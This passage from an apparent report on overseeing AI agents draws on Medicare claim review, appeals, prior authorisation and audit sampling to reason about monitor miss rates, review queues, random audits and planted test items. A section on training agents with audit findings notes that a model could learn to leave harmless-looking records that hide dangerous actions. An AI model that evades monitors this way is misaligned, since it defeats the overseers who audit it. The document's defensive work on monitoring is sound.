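Medicare usually pays a claim that passes without anyone having read it. These edits refuse a far larger share of claims than the 0.4% of harmless actions flagged by the monitor in the running example. In 2024, Medicare initially denied 8% of claims from hospitals and similar institutions, 10% of claims from doctors and outpatient services, and 14% of claims for medical equipment. At the 2023 volume, that is more than 100 million denials a year. People review under 1% of claims, so software must make most of these denials. Medicare can tolerate this many because the patient has normally had the treatment already, and the doctor can correct a mistake or appeal.

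If the contractor selects the claim for human review, it asks the doctor for the patient's records, and a nurse or another clinician checks whether they support the bill. The contractor has 30 days from receiving the records to decide. Providers do much of the work in this step. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, estimated in replies to public comments in the early 2010s that a provider needs 30 minutes to prepare the documents for one claim. Commenters' estimates ranged from 30 minutes to three hours.

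Contractors can also ask for the records after Medicare has paid. If they decide the payment was improper, the doctor gets a letter demanding the money back. The doctor can appeal through five levels and keeps the money during the first two.

### How many claims people review

GAO's 2016 report counted the reviews that three types of contractor did over two years. The regional contractors process and pay claims, the recovery auditors look for past overpayments, and a supplemental contractor does studies that CMS orders.

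| Reviews in 2013 and 2014 | Before payment | After payment |
|---|---|---|
| Regional contractors | 2,978,945 | 75,916 |
| Recovery auditors | 303,090 | 1,677,023 |
| Supplemental contractor | 0 | 178,167 |

The regional contractors reviewed about 1.4 million claims in 2013. All three types of contractor together reviewed an average of about 2.6 million a year, when Medicare was paying around 1.2 billion claims a year, so people read roughly one claim in 460. The share has not grown much since, if at all. GAO's *Medicare* (2026) puts it at generally less than 1%, though CMS may review every claim from a provider it suspects. By comparison, the reviewers in the running example receive one agent action in 245.

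### Where the savings come from

In its latest full report to Congress, *Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* (2025), CMS estimates that its controls saved Medicare $26.3 billion in fiscal 2024. The total includes some savings from Medicare's private health and drug plans.

| Stage | Savings ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removing providers or ending their billing rights | 12.37 | 47% |
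| Before payment: finding another insurer that should pay first | 6.93 | 26% |
| Before payment: automatic edits | 1.87 | 7% |
| Before payment: human review and prior authorisation | 0.16 | 0.6% |
| After payment: recovery | 3.65 | 14% |
| Other, such as payment suspensions and penalties for plans | 1.35 | 5% |

The largest figure is the least certain because it is mostly an estimate of what the removed providers would have billed if they had stayed, which nobody can observe. About $9.1 billion of it relates to suppliers suspected of false billing for urinary catheters.

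The catheter case shows what edits can miss. In 2023 and 2024, 15 suppliers allegedly billed Medicare more than $4 billion for catheters that patients did not need and never received. An edit that checks one claim at a time is unlikely to catch this if each claim looks ordinary, but a sudden rise in one supplier's billing is easy to see. CMS suspended payments to the suppliers without having to review each claim first, and reports that this kept back over 99% of the money.

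Human review before payment accounts for very little of the total, but its value is probably greater than the table shows. GAO notes that many improper claims can be identified only by someone who reads the records and uses clinical judgement. Investigators also rely on these reviews when they decide which providers to suspend or remove, and CMS counts the resulting savings elsewhere.

CMS (2026) reports a record $41.9 billion in savings for fiscal year 2025, 68% of it from avoided payments and 15% from recoveries. Avoided payments include automatic denials as well as removals, so the share that depends on guesses about future billing is unclear.

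### The dispute over "pay and chase"

Officials call paying first and recovering the money later "pay and chase". GAO argued in 2016 that Medicare should do less of it. Contractors told GAO that they review a claim in much the same way before and after payment, so the main difference is the work of recovering money already paid. The government has to send demands, track debts and manage repayment plans, and it does not always get the money back. Each year from 2007 to 2010, Medicare classed as uncollectible 6 to 9% of the overpayments its contractors identified.

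Providers lose more when claims are reviewed before payment. A hospital that appeals a denial made before payment goes without the money during the appeal and receives no interest if it wins. If the denial comes after payment, the hospital keeps the money through two levels of appeal. Hospitals could also discuss a recovery auditor's finding informally after payment, but CMS considered this impractical before payment because of the 30-day limit. Hospitals told CMS that slow payment could threaten their solvency. CMS replied that it planned to review only about 2.2 million claims a year before payment, fewer than half the number that arrived in a single day. The low total would do little to help a provider whose claims made up a large part of the 2.2 million.

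GAO recommended that CMS ask Congress to permanently allow recovery auditors to review claims before payment. By law, these auditors receive a percentage of the overpayments the government recovers, generally 9 to 17.5%, so they normally can't review claims before payment, when there is nothing to recover. In an experiment from 2012 to 2014, CMS let them do so in 11 states and paid them a share of the amounts they denied. CMS officials considered the experiment a success.

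The health department disagreed, replying that other contractors already reviewed claims before payment and that it was moving away from pay and chase by other means, including prior authorisation, stricter screening of new providers, and software that looks for suspicious billing. In January 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with no action by CMS.

GAO's general point is sound, but its own figures suggest that checking before payment would bring only a modest gain for ordinary errors, since the government could still hope to collect over 90% of what reviewers identified afterward. The case for checking first is much stronger for fraud. CMS's 2025 annual report, *Crushing Fraud*, notes that by the time the agency discovers an improper payment, the provider may have spent the money or disappeared. GAO also lacked the data to compare the cost-effectiveness of the two kinds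 of review directly. Two regional contractors counted a denied claim as saving the full amount billed, which one of them estimated at three to four times what Medicare would have allowed. CMS introduced a uniform method for calculating savings in 2019.

The department did not mention the auditors' incentives in its reply, though these were arguably a better objection. In 2013, 78% of the auditors' reviews were of inpatient hospital claims, but such claims accounted for only about 28% of improper payments in 2012. The auditors identified an average of $3,085 in improper payments per inpatient claim they reviewed after payment, compared with $308 per physician claim. When reviewer time is scarce, choosing the claims with the most money at stake is close to optimal under decision theory. But the auditors' fees did not reflect the burden their denials placed on hospitals and on the people who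 heard the appeals.

### The appeals backlog

The auditors most often targeted claims for short hospital stays. They denied many of these claims, saying the hospital could have treated the patient as an outpatient, for which Medicare usually pays less. It is often debatable whether a patient needed to be admitted, and hospitals filed many appeals.

Administrative law judges hear the third level of appeal and normally have 90 days to decide. New appeals at this level rose from about 42,000 in fiscal year 2010 to about 433,000 in 2014, according to a separate GAO report on appeals. This was far more than the judges could handle. By 2015, more than 800,000 appeals were waiting, and cases took years instead of months.

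The government cleared the backlog mostly by reducing the number of cases. In 2014, CMS offered to pay hospitals 68% of the value of their disputed short-stay claims if they withdrew the appeals, and settled several hundred thousand claims this way. CMS, and later Congress, also barred the auditors from questioning whether short stays were necessary for patients admitted between October 2013 and the end of 2015. The auditors' total reviews fell from 1.46 million in 2013 to 0.52 million in 2014. Congress gave the hearings office much more money in 2018. That November, after hospitals had sued, a federal judge ordered the department to clear the remaining backlog of about 427,000 appeals by the end of fiscal year 2022, and almost all of it was gone by then.

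The settlement ended many disputes without anyone deciding who was right. Medicare paid 68% of each settled claim, whether it owed the full amount or nothing.

Appeals still reverse many of the auditors' findings. In fiscal year 2024, the auditors recovered $382 million in overpayments, but CMS counted only $228 million as savings after subtracting underpayments returned to providers and collections overturned on appeal. The auditors identified $37 million in underpayments, which implies that appeals overturned roughly $118 million. Some of these appeals probably concerned money collected in earlier years. Auditors must return their fee when they lose an appeal, which gives them some reason to avoid weak cases.

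An organisation that refuses agent actions could create a second queue in the same way. If the organisation in the running example refused every flagged action without review, it would refuse 400 harmless ones a day. If users disputed a quarter of these and each dispute took ten minutes to settle, the disputes would take about 17 hours a day, compared with 13.6 hours to review all the flags.

### Prior authorisation and the WISeR model

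Under *prior authorisation*, a provider asks for approval before treating the patient. This is Medicare's closest equivalent to an approval prompt. CMS uses it for a small set of services that providers often bill without good reason, such as eyelid surgery, spinal implants and back braces. In fiscal year 2024, reviewers refused 27.1% of about 176,000 requests for equipment and 20.8% of about 424,000 requests for hospital outpatient services.

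MedPAC reports that payments for braces and similar supports fell by 85% between 2021 and 2024. Refusals alone can't explain a drop of that size, since reviewers approved almost three-quarters of all equipment requests in 2024. Suppliers probably stopped billing for braces they knew would not pass review. Some may also have stopped offering braces that patients needed, and spending figures don't show how much each contributed. Other changes may also have played a part. MedPAC makes this point about a related test for home health care, where payments fell while CMS was also changing how it pays for that care.

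In January 2026, CMS began testing the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in parts of Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for services such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and steroid injections for pain. A provider can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before payment. The model excludes emergencies, services given only to hospital inpatients, and services that would be dangerous to delay. CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031.

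Medical associations and some members of Congress objected before the model started because they feared that patients would wait longer for care and that reviewers would refuse necessary treatment. CMS expects faster decisions and says licensed clinicians, not software alone, will decide on refusals. The exclusions should prevent the most dangerous delays, but a patient in severe pain who waits for an injection is still worse off.

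Evidence from Medicare's private plans, which use prior authorisation much more widely, supports the concern about wrongful refusals. In 2022, the health department's inspector general estimated that 13% of the refusals it examined at large plans were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. Those plans have their own financial reasons to refuse care, so the rate under WISeR could be quite different.

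The strongest objection is that CMS pays the companies a percentage of the spending that their reviews avert. If a company's share were 10%, refusing a $10,000 implant would earn it $1,000 and approving the implant would earn it nothing. CMS adjusts the percentage for performance, including how providers rate the process, but the adjustment would have to be large to offset the incentive to refuse. The recovery auditors show that reviewers respond to such fees. The auditors' mistakes mainly cost hospitals money, whereas a wrongful refusal under WISeR can leave a patient untreated. An organisation that paid an outside firm per approval or per completed task to review agent actions would risk the opposite error, approving actions that should be refused. Paying for each correct decision, whether approval or refusal, would be safer, but someone would have to check a sample of the decisions to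 calculate the fee.

### Unemployment claims in 2020

Unemployment claims grew much faster at the start of the pandemic than Medicare appeals had. New claims rose from around 200,000 a week to more than 6 million in the last full week of March 2020. State offices staffed for the usual volume had about thirty times as much work.

Congress and the states chose to pay people quickly. A new federal programme, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, covered self-employed people and others who did not qualify for ordinary benefits. At first, applicants could certify their own eligibility and receive the minimum benefit without proof of past earnings. Congress did not require documents until the end of December 2020. States also relaxed some of their usual requirements.

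During the pandemic, organised groups used stolen identities to file unemployment claims on a large scale. GAO estimated in 2023 that fraud in unemployment programmes over that period came to between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15% of all benefits paid. States have recovered only a small part of it.

Millions of people had suddenly lost their income, and many families would have gone without money for months if the states had held every claim until someone could check it. But some checks did not require more staff. The labour department's inspector general later traced billions of dollars in suspicious payments to Social Security numbers that people had used to claim in more than one state. A computer can compare these numbers across states almost as easily for 6 million claims as for 200,000.

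The states had in effect raised their threshold under load, and people who could file thousands of claims were best able to benefit. An organisation that runs agents would do better to decide in advance which checks need staff, and to keep the automatic ones running whatever the load.

### The $186 billion total

Federal agencies reported about $186 billion in improper payments for fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026). Medicare accounted for $57 billion, including $28.8 billion from the fee-for-service programme. Agencies estimate these totals mainly by checking samples of payments.

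| Type of improper payment | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Overpayments | 153.1 |
| Payments without enough documents to tell | 14.3 |
| Underpayments | 10.0 |
| Right amount, but the agency broke a rule in paying it | 8.4 |

The total is not an estimate of fraud, and CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) says the same of CMS's own programmes. In fee-for-service Medicare, missing or insufficient documentation accounted for 68% of improper payments. Stricter paperwork rules can therefore raise the figure even if providers do nothing differently. After Medicare began requiring proof that a doctor had examined each home health patient in person, the improper payment rate for home health care rose from 6% in 2012 to 51% in 2014.

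The total covers only 64 programmes at 15 agencies. It omits Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, a welfare programme that spent about $16.5 billion, because the law does not let the health department require the necessary data from states. Inspectors general have also judged some of the agencies' estimates unreliable. GAO warns that the true amount may be significantly higher.

Comparisons between years are risky for the same reason. The total rose by $24 billion from 2024, largely because more programmes reported. A pandemic grant scheme for theatres and other venues reported for the first time and added $10.1 billion; 69% of its payments were improper. The total peaked at $281 billion in 2021, when pandemic unemployment benefits were a major cause.

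### What carries over to AI agents

MedPAC, GAO and CMS write about claims and do not compare them with agent actions. The comparison is this report's inference, and it fits better in some respects than in others.

Simple automatic rules can come first in both cases. Medicare runs its edits on every claim before people or more elaborate software look at a few. An organisation could likewise refuse duplicate payments, payments to unknown accounts, or orders for impossible quantities before its monitor checks anything. These rules give the same answer at any load, but they suit payments better than general computer work. Medicare can write 4.5 million edits because every claim uses the same standard codes, whereas an agent can delete a database in many ways, and a rule that looks for one command will miss the others.

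Checks on who may submit claims also carry over to AI agents. Medicare sorts its 2.9 million enrolled providers into three levels of risk. For the 90% in the lowest level, it checks licences and databases. It adds unannounced visits for the next 8%, and fingerprint checks for new applicants in the highest level. It also watches newcomers more closely. By June 2025, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, had reviewed claims from 668 hospices under a programme aimed at new ones and had removed 122 of them.

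Reviewers can then check fewer claims as a provider builds a good record. In one Medicare test, home health agencies start with a review of every claim. After six months, those that have followed the rules can switch to spot checks on 5% of claims. An organisation could treat a new AI agent the same way, but only for selected types of action. In the running example, spot checks on 5% of all 100,000 daily actions would mean 5,000 reviews a day, which would occupy about 21 people.

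The catheter case supports pausing the source instead of reviewing each item. When an agent's behaviour changes suddenly, suspending it takes one decision, while reviewing its actions could take hundreds. Everyone who deals with the agent needs to know about the suspension. Until December 2025, CMS suspended providers without telling the insurers that cover patients' share of the bill. Some of these insurers kept paying the catheter suppliers, and private plans may have lost tens of millions of dollars. An agent suspended in one system could likewise keep acting through another.

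The comparison is weakest on reversibility. If Medicare identifies an improper payment, it can usually ask for the money back, and its loss on one claim is limited to the amount of that claim. A database deleted without a backup can't be recovered, and the damage may be far greater than anyone expected. If an organisation could always recover 92% of a $10,000 loss, as Medicare roughly could with identified overpayments, the remaining harm would be $800, and the minimum chance of danger that justifies a $3 review would rise from 0.03% to about 0.4%.

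Money paid in error can be recovered only if someone discovers the error. In fiscal year 2024, reviews after payment recovered about $670 million for fee-for-service Medicare, or 2% of that year's estimated $31.7 billion in improper payments. Many of the rest were correct payments with poor paperwork, which the government may have had no reason to reclaim. But even if only a third of the $31.7 billion was money Medicare should not have paid, it recovered about 6% of that third. An organisation that lets agents run reversible actions by default should therefore not count on reversing the bad ones unless it can reliably find them while they can still be reversed.

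Medicare also has much more time for review. A contractor has up to 30 days to pay a clean claim, and can look at the provider's other claims in the meantime. An agent usually waits minutes at most. For payments, an organisation could create a similar delay by letting the agent submit invoices immediately but sending the money a few days later. That would not help with commands that take effect as soon as they run.

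Finally, providers who bill falsely can lose their billing rights or go to prison, which discourages many false claims that reviewers would have missed. An AI agent does not face prison, and if it misunderstands its instructions, penalizing it for one mistake may not prevent the next. The people who deploy it do respond to consequences, so the nearest equivalent is to charge the team that runs the agent for its mistakes.

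## Audit sampling: estimating what the flags miss

Reviewers who see only flagged actions cannot tell how many dangerous actions the monitor misses. In the running example, about 8 of the day's 408 flags are dangerous. The queue would look the same whether the monitor missed 1.7 other dangerous actions (a 17% miss rate), as the example assumes, or 83 (a 91% miss rate).

To tell these cases apart, the organisation needs a random audit sample that includes unflagged actions. If reviewers picked whatever looked suspicious, they would learn little about dangerous actions that look ordinary, which are probably the ones a monitor misses most often.

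### Medicare's random sample

Medicare has the same problem with the claims it pays without human review. CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* describes the programme Medicare uses to estimate its errors. Each year, CERT draws a random sample of claims and asks the providers to send the patients' records within 45 days. Reviewers check whether the records support each claim under Medicare's rules. If a provider sends nothing, the claim counts as an error, according to an earlier version of the page.

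For the 2025 estimate, CERT drew 49,061 claims submitted between July 2023 and June 2024 and based the estimate on 37,651 of them, about one in 29,000 of the claims Medicare processes in a year. AAPC, a trade body for medical coders, reports that CMS has permanently cut the sample from 50,000 claims to 37,500. According to CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025), 6.55% of spending was improper, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.9% to 7.2%.

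Providers had sent no records for 12% of this money and insufficient records for another 53%, so most of it was not clearly misspent. (MedPAC gives 68% for the two together, which matches CMS's data for 2024.) Reviewers have only the claim and the records, so a missing doctor's order can make a payment improper even if the patient needed and received the treatment. In the 2025 sample, 160 claims from nursing facilities lacked such an order.

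By contrast, a provider who forges complete records may pass CERT's review. Sparrow (2009), a Harvard researcher on health insurance fraud, told a Senate committee that anyone who wants to steal from Medicare should "learn to bill your lies correctly". He was describing the automatic checks before payment, but CERT's reviewers also depend on documents that the provider supplies. They usually can't see a provider's billing pattern either, because the sample contains only a few scattered claims from any one provider. CMS's *Medicare Fee for Service 2007 Improper Payments Report* names one kind of potential fraud that CERT can identify, a provider who can't be found when CERT requests records.

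If an organisation audited its agents from the agents' own logs, thin logs would inflate the error rate, and a plausible log could hide real damage. OMB, the White House budget office, tells agencies to estimate the payments they cannot judge separately from those they know to be wrong. An organisation could do the same for agent actions. Auditors should also check evidence that the agent did not write, such as the state of the database afterwards.

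### How many items to review

OMB also sets the precision standard for federal estimates. Under its current guidance, from 2021, an estimate counts as statistically valid if it comes with a confidence interval, and each agency chooses a suitable interval with its statistician. There is no fixed margin of error, whereas OMB's earlier guidance called for an estimate within 2.5 percentage points at 90% confidence.

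The sample size needed for a given margin is

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the expected error rate, $d$ is the margin, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate a rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, an auditor needs 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 items. The total number of items hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it.

CERT's sample is about twenty times as large, but its margin is still 0.65 points. A simple random sample of that size, with claims of equal value, would give a margin of about 0.25 points. CERT's margin is wider mainly because it measures dollars rather than claims, so a few expensive claims can move the result a lot.

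A margin of error in percentage points suits errors that affect several percent of payments, but not rare dangerous actions. In the running example, 0.01% of actions are dangerous. An estimate of zero, plus or minus 2.5 percentage points, would have met the old federal standard even though it is consistent with as many as 2,500 dangerous actions a day.

When an audit finds no errors at all, the *rule of three* gives a quick upper limit. If a share $p$ of actions is dangerous, the chance that $n$ random reviews find none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives roughly

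$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an organisation reviews 3,000 randomly chosen actions and finds none dangerous, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all its actions are dangerous. At 100,000 actions a day, that could still mean nearly 100 dangerous actions daily. A US regulation reproduced by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, uses nearly the same calculation. It lets auditors check 29 items from any population of 66 or more when the maximum tolerable error rate is 10%. If 10% of the items were wrong, a random sample of 29 would contain no errors slightly less than 5% of the time.

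Finding even one rare item takes far more work. If reviewers sample a fraction $f$ of the day's 100,000 actions, the chance that they miss all 10 dangerous ones is about $(1-f)^{10}$. To reduce that chance to 5%, they would have to sample 26% of the actions. That is 26,000 reviews, a day's work for 108 people.

### Sampling some groups more heavily

Auditors can do better if they know where errors are likely or costly. In *stratified sampling*, they divide the items into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. For most types of claim, CERT uses about 100 strata based on the service, and it divides some expensive services further by how risky each provider's profile looks.

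Because some strata are sampled more heavily than others, the results need weights. For example, medical equipment accounts for 2% of Medicare's payments but 23% of the claims sampled for the estimate.

| Type of claim | Payments ($ billion) | Claims reviewed | Improper share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital inpatient stays | 118.5 | 8,750 | 3.1% |
| Other institutions, such as nursing facilities | 197.9 | 8,651 | 6.7% |
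| Doctors, laboratories and similar services | 114.1 | 11,600 | 8.4% |
| Medical equipment | 9.4 | 8,650 | 24.1% |

Averaging the four rates by the number of claims reviewed would give 10.4%, which is far too high. The correct weights are the payments:

$$\hat R = \frac{\sum_i T_i\,\hat r_i}{\sum_i T_i}$$

where $T_i$ is the known total paid in group $i$ and $\hat r_i$ is the improper share estimated from its sample. This gives 6.5%. CMS applies the same principle to groups based on its regional contractors.

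*Monetary-unit sampling*, which financial auditors use, takes this further by giving every dollar the same chance of selection. Suppose an organisation's agents pay out $1 million a day and auditors can check 50 payments. The auditors list the payments with a running total, pick a random starting point in the first $20,000, and select every 20,000th dollar from there. They then check the whole payment each selected dollar belongs to. A $400 payment has a 2% chance of selection, and a payment of $20,000 or more is certain to be selected.

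Each selected dollar stands for $20,000 of spending. If auditors find that a $400 payment was $100 too high, a quarter of it was wrong, so they project an error of $5,000. For payments larger than $20,000, they count the actual error. The method's weakness is that it rarely selects payments recorded as much smaller than they should have been.

Most agent actions have no price, but auditors could instead sample each action with a probability proportional to its guessed harm. They would then divide each error they found by that action's chance of selection. Bad guesses would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it, as long as every action had some chance of selection.

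### Using the 72 spare reviews

In the running example, two reviewers have time for 72 more reviews a day after reading all the flags. If they use these for audits, 250 days a year, the number of missed dangerous actions they find depends mostly on which unflagged actions they choose to review.

| Actions sampled | Number per day | Missed dangerous actions among them | Found per year |
|---|---|---|---|
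| All unflagged actions | 99,592 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Actions the quick filter flagged and the careful check cleared | about 8,100 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Irreversible actions | about 800 | 1.7, if all the misses are here | 38 |

Audits drawn at random from all unflagged actions would find a dangerous action the monitor missed about once in three years. If the reviewers found nothing in the first year, after 18,000 audits, the rule of three means the monitor could still be missing up to 17 dangerous actions a day, ten times the true number. The reviewers would need almost ten years for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

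Given the error rates Anthropic measured for the two stages, auditing the actions that the careful check cleared works about eight times as well, but it can't reveal what the quick filter missed.

The last row assumes that 0.8% of all actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's usage data, and that every dangerous action the monitor misses is among them. If reviewers found 38 misses in a year, the organisation could estimate that the monitor misses between 1.2 and 2.3 dangerous actions a day, a miss rate between 13% and 22%. If only half of the misses were irreversible, reviewers would find 19 a year, and the organisation would have no evidence about the other half.

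Stratified sampling could cover both irreversible and reversible actions. Suppose reviewers audit 60 irreversible actions and 12 reversible ones each day. If all the misses are irreversible, reviewers would find about 32 in a year. They audit about one in 13 irreversible actions, so counting each find as 13 misses gives the correct estimate of 1.7 misses a day. Without this weighting, the estimate from 32 finds in 18,000 audits would be 177 a day. Even after 3,000 clean audits of reversible actions, there could still be up to 99 misses a day among them.

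Audits also use the spare time that keeps the review queue short. If reviewers audit whenever no flag is waiting, and finish their current audit before taking a new flag, the mean wait for flags rises from 5.2 minutes to 6.7. This increase seems reasonable. If reviewers treated audits and flags equally, utilisation would reach 100% and the queue would grow without limit.

### When auditors miss things too

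All of these figures hold only if reviewers recognise every dangerous action they review. If they caught only 13.6%, the rate for testers in Anthropic's experiment, they would find about 5 of the 38 unflagged dangerous actions in each year's audit sample.

The monitor's miss rate is the number of dangerous actions it missed divided by all dangerous actions, missed and flagged, so the estimate can still be right if reviewers overlook the same share of both. But Anthropic's testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the monitor blocked and only 5% of those it allowed. Reviewers with those catch rates would estimate a miss rate of 7% when the true rate was 17%.

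Reviewers can also mistake harmless actions for dangerous ones. If they did so for one harmless action in a thousand, a year of audits across all unflagged actions would produce 18 false finds and, on average, 0.3 real ones. A second person should therefore check every find, which takes little time because there are so few.

Medicare's audit program, CERT, has missed many errors in the claims it reviewed. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) had a second contractor repeat CERT's review of 363 medical equipment claims for 2006, using the same procedures and the same limited records. Both reviews found errors in the same 23 claims, and the second contractor found errors in 39 more. CERT had therefore caught 37% of the claims that the second contractor judged to be wrong.

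The standard of review can matter more than the reviewers' attention. Home Health & Hospice Week's *Firestorm Erupts When CMS Lowballs DME Error Rate* reports that CERT published a 2006 error rate of 7.5% for medical equipment, but the inspector general concluded it should have been 28.9%. CMS had orally told the contractor to apply looser criteria.

A later re-review shows how hard it is to decide which standard is right. HomeCare, a trade magazine, reports that another contractor found 175 errors in 250 equipment claims from the 2008 sample, where CERT had found 23. CERT's contractor accepted only 17 of the additional errors. Most of the dispute was about whether the documents proved medical need. HHS OIG's *Independent Contractor's Review of Durable Medical Equipment Claims* (2009) concluded that the results gave no assurance that the published rate was accurate.

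Sparrow told Corporate Crime Reporter that the government knows how to measure fraud but avoids it because the news would be too bad. His method also uses a random sample, but reviewers investigate each claim thoroughly enough to find out whether Medicare should have paid it. That could mean asking patients whether they received the treatment, which takes much longer than reading records, so the sample would have to be smaller. The trade-off is often worthwhile, because a larger sample narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct for errors that every reviewer overlooks.

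An organisation can at least apply a constant standard for what counts as a dangerous action. Medicare's overall error rate rose from 3.6% in 2008 to 12.4% in 2009, when CMS began to apply its documentation rules more strictly. If an organisation changes its standard, it should have reviewers judge some old cases again under the new one, to separate the effect of the new standard from a real change in its agents' behaviour.

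### Audits as a deterrent

Random audits can also prevent harm if the people responsible fear getting caught. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*, and they developed the theory in the 1960s to plan arms-control inspections. Suppose a supplier gains $g$ from a false invoice that nobody checks, and loses $F$ if an auditor checks it. Cheating doesn't pay, on average, if the chance $a$ of an audit is high enough:

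$$a > \frac{g}{g+F}$$

If a supplier would gain $1,000 from a false invoice but lose a $49,000 contract if caught, auditing just over 2% of invoices is enough to deter the fraud. The audits have to be unpredictable, because a supplier who knows auditors check only invoices above $5,000 will send a smaller one.

In the standard version of the game, some cheating always remains. If nobody cheated, the inspector would stop inspecting, and cheating would become worthwhile again. An organisation can avoid this by committing to an audit rate above the threshold and keeping to it even when audits find nothing.

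The theory fits the people who deploy agents fairly well. If a team has to pay for its agent's mistakes, a higher chance of discovery gives it more reason to set tight limits.

Deterrence works poorly against outside attackers. Someone who hijacks an agent from abroad may face no penalty, so $F$ is close to zero and only checking nearly everything would deter them. Audits can still limit repeated attacks. If reviewers audit 72 of 800 irreversible actions a day and recognise any attack they see, they have a 9% chance of finding an attack that takes one such action, and a 61% chance if it takes ten. The damage may be permanent by then, so audits mainly help to stop the next attempt.

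Audits do not deter a careless agent. They help only if someone uses the findings to change its instructions, its permissions or the monitor.

Training an agent on audit results is a less clear case. Developers could penalise the agent for the dangerous actions that auditors find, and this could change its behaviour. Random selection after the fact helps here, because nothing at the time of the action can reveal whether an auditor will look at it. But 38 finds a year is very little to train on, and one find in three years is far less.

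The training would also penalise only the actions that auditors recognise as dangerous. A model could learn to avoid dangerous actions or to leave records that look harmless, like the provider who submits false claims with the paperwork filled in correctly. The audit results would look equally good in both cases. Developers should therefore keep some audits out of training and base those on evidence that the agent cannot influence.

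### Planting known test items

An organisation can measure how much reviewers miss by putting known dangerous actions into the queue and counting how many they refuse. American airports have long tested X-ray screeners this way. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then displays a notice that it was a test.

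Planted items produce results much faster than audits. If the organisation in the running example plants 10 items a day, it has 200 results after 20 working days. If reviewers refuse 140 of the 200 items, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of 63% to 76%. Reviewing the planted items takes 20 minutes of reviewer time a day.

Test items must cause no damage if a reviewer approves them, as in Anthropic's experiment. They also have to be as hard to recognise as real dangerous actions, so past incidents are a better source than invented examples. Reviewers should not be able to tell whether an item is a flagged action, an audit sample or a test, because they may otherwise read the tests more carefully than the rest.

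Planting test items also changes the detection rate being measured, because people find a larger share of targets when targets are more common. Ten test items a day would raise the dangerous share of the queue from 2% to 4.4%. This helps while the tests continue, but if the organisation stopped them, its reviewers might catch a smaller share of dangerous actions than the tests had indicated.

A test placed in the review queue measures only the reviewers, just as a weapon image projected onto an airport X-ray screen tests only the person watching it. Airports also send undercover testers through the whole checkpoint. ABC News reported in 2015 that such testers had got banned items past American airport staff in 67 of 70 attempts. An organisation could have a test agent attempt dangerous actions on a copy of its systems, to measure the monitor and the reviewers together. Unlike these tests,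 a random audit can find kinds of danger that nobody has thought of.

Auditors can also use planted items to correct the audit results. If they catch 70% of the items planted in their sample and find 27 real missed dangers in a year, they can estimate that the actions they reviewed contained about 39 real dangers (27 / 0.7). If the real dangers are harder to recognise than the planted ones, the true number is higher.
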